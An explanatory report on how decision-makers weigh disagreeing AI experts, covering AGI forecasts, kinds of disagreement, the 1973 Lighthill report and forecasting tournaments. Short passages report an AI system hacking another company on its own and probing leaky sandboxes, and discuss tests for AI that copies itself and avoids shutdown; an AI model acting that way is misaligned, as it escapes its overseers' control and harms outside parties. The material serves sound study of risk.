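# How Boards, Executives and Governments Decide When AI Experts Disagree

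## What technical advice is, who decides, and why AI experts disagree

Technical advice is knowledge or judgement that a specialist gives to someone who has to make a decision. In artificial intelligence (AI), the decision-maker may be a board approving a data centre, a chief executive preparing to release a new model, or a minister drafting a law. Such decisions are expensive and rarely fully reversible. Specialists disagree about how capable AI systems are today, how fast they will improve and how dangerous they may become, and the people in charge usually cannot check the technical arguments themselves.

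In a company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. Directors are legally answerable for the care they take. The chief executive runs the business from day to day and, in practice, controls most of what the board gets to read. Technical staff build and test the systems and know the most about them, and they work for the chief executive. Outside advisers, such as academics and auditors, see less of the inside but are not on the company's payroll, though some receive fees from it. Governments have a similar arrangement, with a minister or governor in the board's place and civil servants between the minister and the scientists. In all these settings, the decision-maker is the person or body with authority to commit the organisation. A technical adviser is someone the decision-maker consults for knowledge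 of how AI systems work, and who has no authority to decide.

### Four powers

An electricity company's board might have to decide whether to build a power station for a cluster of AI data centres. The station would take four years to build and thirty to pay off, so the decision would depend on how much computing people will want in the 2030s and after.

An engineer who writes a memo on the subject has the power to inform. She can put facts in front of the board, but nobody has to read them. The chief scientist has the power to be consulted if company rules require the chief executive to ask for his opinion before the proposal goes to the board. That guarantees him a hearing, but the board can still build against his advice. A bank that must approve each instalment of the loan has veto power, which means it can stop or delay the project but cannot order the company to build something else.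 Only the board has the power to decide, which means committing the money and answering for what happens.

The difference between consultation and a veto matters only when the adviser objects. A "safety committee" may hold any of the four powers, and which one depends on the rule for what happens after it objects. But a chief executive who chooses which memos reach the board has more influence than the formal rules give him, and an engineer whom the company cannot replace may have an undocumented veto.

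### The range of opinion in late 2026

Much of the disagreement among AI experts is about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability. Timelines are best given as probability distributions. People most often forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Experts define AGI differently, sometimes differently enough to explain why their forecasts seem to disagree by years.

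The heads of three leading AI companies expect very powerful systems soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). In April he had thought AGI very likely within five years, and two months later he said three to five, according to a Chinese news report (澎湃新闻, 2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is a stricter standard than many people use.

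The forecast of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, depends on scaling laws, the observed regularity by which models grow more capable as developers train them with more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that if those laws hold for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast of 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He gave no date for the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control.

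Forecasters outside the companies tend to give wider ranges. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in spring 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord forecast when transformative AI will arrive. He was referring, loosely, to AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Ord also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

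Forecasts centred on a date decades away used to be easier to find. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work was once 2045. Erdil's estimates have moved earlier since 2023.

Other sceptics decline to name a date. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, said in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because present systems lack reliability and deep understanding (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*). Hassabis could agree with him about 2027, since two to three years from October 2026, taken literally, means late 2028 at the earliest. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with Amodei more about danger than about dates. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and thinks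 Amodei is "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Another position falls outside the range from soon to late. On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation and the worldview behind it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They want serious reform of institutions and a central role for resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

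Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics score high on the first and low on the second. These critics see slowing the technology as the main way to keep people safe. People who treat present professions and rules as fixed are at the opposite end. In medicine, for example, one side expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, while the other replies that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials take years and ask how to make them faster.

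Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had published an earlier version in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a potential superintelligence. In 2026 they still emphasize that institutions change slowly, but they also give considerable room to fast progress, including the possibility of AI automating AI research, which they now plan to measure. On this view, the electricity company's board could accept Hassabis's date for AGI and still expect its customers to take many years to change how they work.

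### Five kinds of disagreement

Some disputes concern present facts, such as whether today's AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, which has no answer key. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by having agents write research papers using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet do such work, although AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where a computer can verify success. Anyone who disagrees can run a better agent and send its papers to the same reviewers. The main obstacle is that companies hold models that outsiders cannot test.

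No test run today can show whether a forecast is right. For example, OpenAI said in June 2026 that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its own staff, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan. Time will show whether that is right, but an organisation that waits to find out will have made its decision by default. Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that uncertainty about timelines in general will probably last until the events are upon us.

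People may also agree about what happened and disagree about the cause. Altman spoke in July 2026, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which developers test software. Amodei, writing before that incident, warned that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might not be far off. LeCun's explanation implies that developers should build better sandboxes, but these would only delay further incidents if the cause is what the models try to do. Experiments can help identify the cause, for instance by putting several models in the same flawed sandbox and seeing which of them look for a way out.

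Causal disagreements about the long run are harder to test. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history and technological change. One of their examples is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who grants that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but holds that successive technologies together form one unending exponential curve. A sceptic can see a decade of AI progress as a single technology on its way to levelling off, and the past data fit both readings.

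Experts also disagree because they define terms differently. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026); in December he said humanity was on the eve of it. He could say both without AI having regressed in between, because the word has no agreed threshold. Neither does AGI, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers also contest the concepts it is built on, intelligence and generality. Ord defends the term by comparing it to a cloud that hikers are walking up into. They can plan sensibly for the cloud from the valley, though nobody can say at which step they entered it. The vagueness causes the most trouble when the threshold is near, but it also makes forecasts harder to compare. Kokotajlo's 2030 and Ord's 2038 refer to different thresholds,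 so some of the eight years between them may be a difference of wording, which the parties can resolve only by agreeing on a meaning, not by gathering more data.

The last kind of disagreement is about values. Altman describes himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but says he cares more about people thriving and staying in control of the future, which is why he has come to support limits on AI that improves itself. Another accelerationist could agree with all his predictions but give more weight to speed.

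Evidence can settle how likely an accident is, but not how heavily to weigh an accident against the benefits of releasing a model. Suppose two directors agree that a release carries a 1% chance of a serious accident. The first thinks the accident would be 50 times as bad as the release is good, so the expected harm is half the benefit (0.01 × 50), and she votes to release. The second thinks it would be 500 times as bad, which makes the expected harm five times the benefit, and votes against. Further testing then lowers the estimated chance to 0.1%. The expected harm falls to 0.05 of the benefit for the first director and 0.5 of it for the second, and both vote to release. They now agree about this model because the probability changed, but they still differ tenfold in how bad they think an accident would be.

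Real disputes mix these kinds, so it helps to look for the crux, the question whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion. Hassabis says that legislating before people understand the technology almost certainly produces wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none. Amodei wants the government to block models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. But Amodei says he too thought detailed legislation premature in 2023 and 2024, for much the same reason as Hassabis, and changed his mind once the risks had become definite enough to test for. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how well people understand the risks now, rather than about values, and evidence can narrow it.

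### Choosing between two experts

A director who has sorted a dispute in this way may still face two specialists who contradict each other on a technical point. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use, and cannot become an expert before she has to choose. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other. He lists five sources of evidence, all of which are harder to use when the dispute is about AI.

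A board can start with the experts' own arguments. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which she can. Most premises in a technical argument are esoteric, so she can seldom judge the argument directly, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other does not, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Polish and quickness are poor evidence because people can rehearse them. AI leaders mostly state their views in interviews, podcasts and essays, where nobody has to answer a rebuttal, and calling an opponent deluded does little to show a listener who is right. But if Fisher and Severini are right that many premises about AI's effects are not technical, a board can judge some of them better than Goldman's novice could. Directors who have watched their company take six years to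 replace its billing software, for example, know something about organisational change that a machine-learning researcher may not.

Counting heads seems the obvious next step, and Goldman shows when it fails. Say a director starts at even odds on some claim, and that expert X is twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes it should move her to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. What a second expert, Y, adds depends on this ratio:

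P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If the ratio is also 2, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If Y would follow X just as readily when X is wrong, the ratio is 1 and the director should stay at 67%, however many more such followers there are. To go higher, she needs some reason to think that Y could have caught X's mistake, by looking at separate evidence or by checking X's reasons critically. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions. He argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. At the least, a careful person's decision to follow X is itself some evidence that X is reliable.

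Hassabis, Amodei and Altman each see unreleased results from their own companies, but all three also draw on the same scaling trends and published research. Their agreement should therefore count for more than one opinion but much less than three independent ones. A public statement with many signatures should likewise count for less than the number of signatures suggests. When the Center for AI Safety published a warning about extinction in May 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres treated it as the view of the scientists. Fisher and Severini write that this glossed over deep divisions among them.

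Credentials, Goldman's third source, are a kind of agreement too, since they record that established experts approved of someone's training. In AI, they don't help a decision-maker choose between the leading opponents. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 warning, and LeCun, who doesn't share its fear, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. The award is also only weak evidence that someone can judge labour markets or predict when something will happen, because it recognises skill at building neural networks.

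To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it is large enough to justify asking who paid. In AI, the same question applies to nearly everyone. OpenAI published its March 2028 goal on the day it confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing, as 新智元 noted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was warning of a "big bubble explosion" among AI companies while raising $1 billion for his own rival approach. Kapoor and colleagues set out their worldview while launching an organisation built on it.

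One might give more weight to people who speak against their own interest. Amodei, whose company sells AI, said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). But the investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that some chief executives who warn about AI stand to profit from rules that keep new competitors out, so such warnings could also serve the speaker's interest. Goldman says the test works when one expert has a clearly stronger motive than the other. Such a clear difference is uncommon among prominent voices on AI, and a board is more likely to find it by hiring someone with nothing to sell.

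Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can often check a prediction later even if they couldn't assess it when the expert made it. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. There is little evidence of this kind for AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 public forecasts in September 2026. Five had come due and one had come true, the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Hinton's view that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

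Five results are too few to rank anyone, and the list over-represents the most publicised predictions. All five predicted that AI would do something by a certain date, so they don't test the sceptics' predictions. A verdict of "missed" also doesn't show how far off a forecast was. By June 2026 Amodei could write that models were producing most of the code at major AI companies, which suggests that his error was more in timing than in direction. The same cannot be said of Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

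Some philosophers object that using any of these tests well takes expertise of its own. This is a serious objection for AI, because it takes some knowledge to see that two laboratories rely on the same evidence, or that a forecast failed on a technicality. It applies least to track records, because a board can build one itself. The board can ask each adviser for probabilities on events that anyone will be able to check within a year, write down the answers, and compare them with what happened. That will expose an adviser who is always sure and often wrong. It is weaker evidence about who is right on 2038, since skill at forecasting next year's models may not carry over to a question that far off.

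## The Lighthill report: one outsider judges a field, 1972 to 1973

When all the experts have something to gain, decision-makers can ask a disinterested outsider. Britain's main funder of university science, the Science Research Council, tried this when applications for AI grants began to pile up. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for "a considered appreciation" of the subject, including "its promise and its needs", according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers, *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*.

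### Why the council went outside

The people who knew most about British AI were asking for the money. Edinburgh and Sussex had the two main research groups, and Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how Edinburgh's researchers were also quarrelling among themselves. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had handled much of the routine business of the department Donald Michie directed, left in 1970. Friction over administration and computers then grew until the university considered giving a separate department to Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to studying the mind.

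The council also had advice from its own committees. In 1972 a panel of computer professionals recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, the part of AI concerned with machines rather than brains. Longuet-Higgins thought the panel's reasons were poor.

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. He had never worked in AI, and the council said it chose him to get an unbiased view. He offered his report as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and conversation, to help council members, who were also lay people, before they read the specialist papers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill charged only £491.40, for 39 days at £12.60 a day. He was also frank in a way that people inside the field might not have been. He remarked that scientists who depend on military agencies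 tend to avoid disagreeing in public, in the hope of protecting the total budget.

Lighthill had no grant at stake, but he was not neutral. Agar shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career he had believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The steer alone does not prove that, and Bushell treats the report's independence as a matter of debate. Still, anyone who knew Lighthill's career could have guessed how he would judge research with no application in view.

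### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill finished his report in July 1972. Chilton Computing's online archive, *Lighthill Report*, reproduces his text and the printed replies. He sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks such as reading print, recognising speech, translating or proving theorems. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers build models of the brain or mind and compare them with experimental data. Category B was the "bridge" between the two, which he also called "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing useful work, including programs that played chess or reasoned about toy blocks.

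He found categories A and C respectable but disappointing. Work in category A had to compete with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that outperformed human pilots. He wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". Category C had mainly helped psychologists, by showing them which of their theories could not be made to work. He reported that category B researchers everywhere were deeply discouraged.

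Lighthill's verdict on B mattered most because, in his argument, only a successful bridge between A and C could make AI a single field. He thought automation (A) had more in common with control engineering, and brain modelling (C) with neurobiology, than either had with the other. He held that the bridge was worth building mainly for what it gave to A and C. Since he thought it had given them little, he doubted that AI was a valid field of research at all. Over the next 25 years, he expected A and C to advance by merging with their neighbouring fields, while B lost prestige and then money.

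### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, which was that the number of sequences a program must examine multiplies with every step it looks ahead. A puzzle-solving program with 10 possible moves at each step must examine a million sequences to look 6 steps ahead and a trillion to look 12 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further. Lighthill concluded that faster machines would not solve this problem for programs that relied on search, and that it would get worse as a program's store of knowledge grew.

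Researchers got around the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to ignore. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked but pointed out that people supplied them. Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, did well because its makers had put a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, which he attributed mostly to the human-written formula for scoring positions. He concluded that programs succeed when people supply them with extensive knowledge of a narrow area, and that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

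The best counter-example was a program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which held a conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it but noted that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world.

### Four replies and a review

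The council published the survey and four replies in April 1973 as *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The printed version left out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, so the groups whose funding was at stake could not answer them there.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, redefined B as "basic" research, which aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful to industry or true of brains. He argued that ideas had mostly passed from B to the other two categories, and that Winograd's program rested on ten years of such work. If so, Lighthill had treated the best result of category B as an exception to it. Sutherland was much more critical of British AI. He put much of it about seven years behind the main American laboratories and thought there were too few good researchers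 to justify spending, say, £1 million at once. He wanted to send young scientists to America, buy a PDP-10 and back the few able people for five to seven years.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He wrote that several of the programming ideas Sutherland credited to AI were older or came from elsewhere, and that AI was too mixed to deserve either a ban or privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins also sided with Lighthill, except that he wanted more attention to the mind's "software" and less to the brain's hardware. He proposed calling this work "cognitive science". He had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of B, because he thought some general problems recurred across the study of language, vision and reasoning.

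Michie wrote the fullest defence. He compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics and which nobody would call a bridge between aircraft and birds. He also attacked Lighthill's method. The report listed about fifty people whose writings or comments had helped, including the leading Americans, but Michie said Lighthill had read the Americans' publications without asking for their opinions. The United States was then supporting at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Michie's complaint about the three categories is weaker because, as Agar found, his own survey of computing in 1964 showed two similar areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

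Two of the replies broadly favoured Lighthill and two opposed him, but the council could have learned little from that split. Longuet-Higgins and Michie were on opposite sides of a departmental quarrel, and Sutherland worked at the other main centre of British AI. Needham and Sutherland both said that they were not AI experts. According to Agar, Flowers had also named both of them in spring 1972 to a small group that he would chair, with Lighthill as a member and nobody from Edinburgh.

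A more technical answer came from John McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, his 1974 review of the symposium, he objected that the three categories had no place for AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem-solving in their own right. He added that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also pointed out that Lighthill, like early chess programmers, had wrongly assumed that the scoring formula mattered most. Experiments showed that programs usually went wrong by failing to examine the right line of play. A specialist would probably have corrected this mistake in draft. McCarthy also conceded a good deal, writing that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked.

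### The debate at the Royal Institution

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Gregory on the BBC's *Controversy*, a series that put a scientist with a contentious thesis in front of a panel of opponents and an audience (Cole 2017). The programme was listed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. The council had to decide a different question, whether basic AI research deserved grants. A viewer could have agreed with Lighthill about robots and still have supported grants for work like Winograd's.

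McCarthy (1973), in *Outline of Debate Presentation*, planned to ask why anyone should declare the field a failure after only 25 years. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled making this point with the example of turbulence, which physicists had studied for a century without fully understanding. Lighthill, one of the world's leading experts on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. In 1990 McCarthy regretted that the BBC had cut this exchange, because viewers could have used it to judge Lighthill's standard for abandoning a science, although McCarthy (1974) had called the editing fair in a letter to the producer.

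The story depends on McCarthy's memory, but any decision-maker can ask a lone assessor what else he or she would stop funding by the same standard. The two sides broadly agreed about what the programs of 1973 could do. They disagreed about whether a science with no early application was worth funding, which is largely a matter of values. With only one assessor, the council could easily mistake his view on that question for a finding about AI. A second assessor who valued basic science more could have read the same papers in the same two months and shown the council that the answer depended on the assessor's values.

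### What happened to the money

Agar's notes record that eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers about the report in May 1973. Lighthill had only the power to inform. He made no costed recommendations and expected the council's boards and committees to settle the details. Even so, Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result of the report, and Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. Neither gives figures, so the size of the cut is uncertain. Research continued, and a review meeting in September 1982 led to new money through the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for computing.

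The report also affected who was in charge at Edinburgh. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had allowed the university to reorganise, so that AI there flourished "while Michie moved to the sidelines". But in *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) called the result a "shotgun divorce" between the two wings of the field and wrote of an "AI winter" in Britain. Both men had reputations to defend. In an October 1982 review, Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the department had survived but was short of both.

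Haigh disputes the claim, common in popular histories, that the report set off a worldwide AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than membership of the society as a whole. These figures measure interest rather than funding and are little guide to Britain, but they are evidence against a general collapse. American military funding did become harder to get, but Haigh attributes that to a 1973 law, passed out of concern about the military's influence on universities, which barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without direct military relevance. McCarthy, who had good reason to blame Lighthill, supposed in 1990 that the report had done little harm "except to the British competitive position".

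### How the claims have aged

Lighthill was right about the field's record, on the evidence of 1973. Researchers had promised far too much, and some were still doing so. He quoted letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people were possible by 2000. He thought general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and his view proved much more accurate. He was also right that programs of the time needed detailed human knowledge, which the commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s relied on. His argument about the combinatorial explosion gained support during the 1970s, when computer scientists showed that many central AI problems belonged to a class for which every known method could take exponentially long in the worst case.

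The later history of chess supports both sides. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that programs would do much better by 1978. A machine defeated the world champion in 1997, just within the 25 years that Lighthill had tried to foresee, but it combined very fast search with a scoring formula that people had largely designed.

Lighthill forecast that AI would split apart, but American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979, and the field kept its name and its conferences. His inference that the combinatorial explosion would keep general methods out of practical use held up longer, until programs learned from very large amounts of data which possibilities to ignore, without people having to write the rules. Lighthill had considered learning and dismissed it, because in 1972 it worked for speech only with vocabularies about as small as the ten digits. Language models now use one general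 method to translate and to hold conversations, which he had put in separate categories. This doesn't refute his forecast, because he had declined to speculate beyond 2000, but it does count against using that forecast to decide what basic research to fund. Research that takes 30 or 40 years to produce useful results will look like a failure in any review that looks only 25 years ahead.

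## Experiments that made disagreeing experts talk and forecast

The Science Research Council asked one outsider to judge AI and could not easily separate his findings from his values. Another approach is to gather people who disagree, ask each of them for a probability, and give them time and a reason to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict, has used this approach in several studies of AI since 2022.

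### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Of its 169 participants, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events, mostly up to two years ahead. Everyone first forecast alone, then in a team of similar people, then in a team that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The teams competed for money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, and the design encouraged people to write arguments that would make others' forecasts more accurate.

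Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months, discussion had not materially moved either group toward the other. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near term, so a board that asked them only about the next few years could have missed the dispute.

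Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had not heard the arguments about AI and extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

### Eight weeks on one question

The institute's next study ran in April and May 2023 and gave people more time and a single subject. It was an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents work together, often under a neutral umpire, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

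The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

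The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments accounted for little of that five-point fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%, so the two groups' forecasts still did not overlap.

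To test whether the groups had simply misunderstood each other, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The answers mostly matched. Both groups reported, for instance, that sceptics think killing every last person would be very hard. But a reader commenting on the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out one of its main arguments, that survival requires many things to go right.

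AI may not be unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers asked everyone to spend ten minutes forecasting each of the best 33 and chose four for about an hour's work each. For each event, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the risk from AI if it did.

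A good crux has to be reasonably likely and important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some event by 2030. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to her current one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), as they must if she is consistent. By the institute's measure, she would learn about 5% as much from the answer to this question as from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen. At least half of the concerned group had a question that was about as informative or more so.

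The question that would best bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%.

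That average is small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If METR did make such a finding, the sceptics' median would still rise tenfold, though only to 1%. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they worried, whereas the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

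Both groups gave considerable weight to their peers' opinions. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, changed their minds. If advisers on both sides are waiting for their own colleagues to be persuaded, a board that brings in one articulate opponent is unlikely to change their views much.

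Some popular indicators were useless for judging which side was right about extinction. The median member of either group would not have changed their forecast of extinction on learning whether American economic growth would average more than 4% a year up to 2030, or whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles on its own. Boards still have good commercial reasons to follow these indicators.

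The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

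### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. For *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two models separately broke each speaker's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined their work. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, which are roughly the same five kinds that AI disputes generally fall into.

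The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions could not both be right. The models searched those pairs for incompatible premises and labeled a clash a "root" unless settling another clash would make it disappear. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements included whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

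Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 38.6%. On employment, forecasts were the largest group, at 47.8%, mainly because speakers disagreed about whether AI would create new jobs as earlier technologies had. A board worried about extinction should therefore ask its advisers how they think a catastrophe would happen, or why it would not, while a board planning its workforce can learn more by collecting dated predictions.

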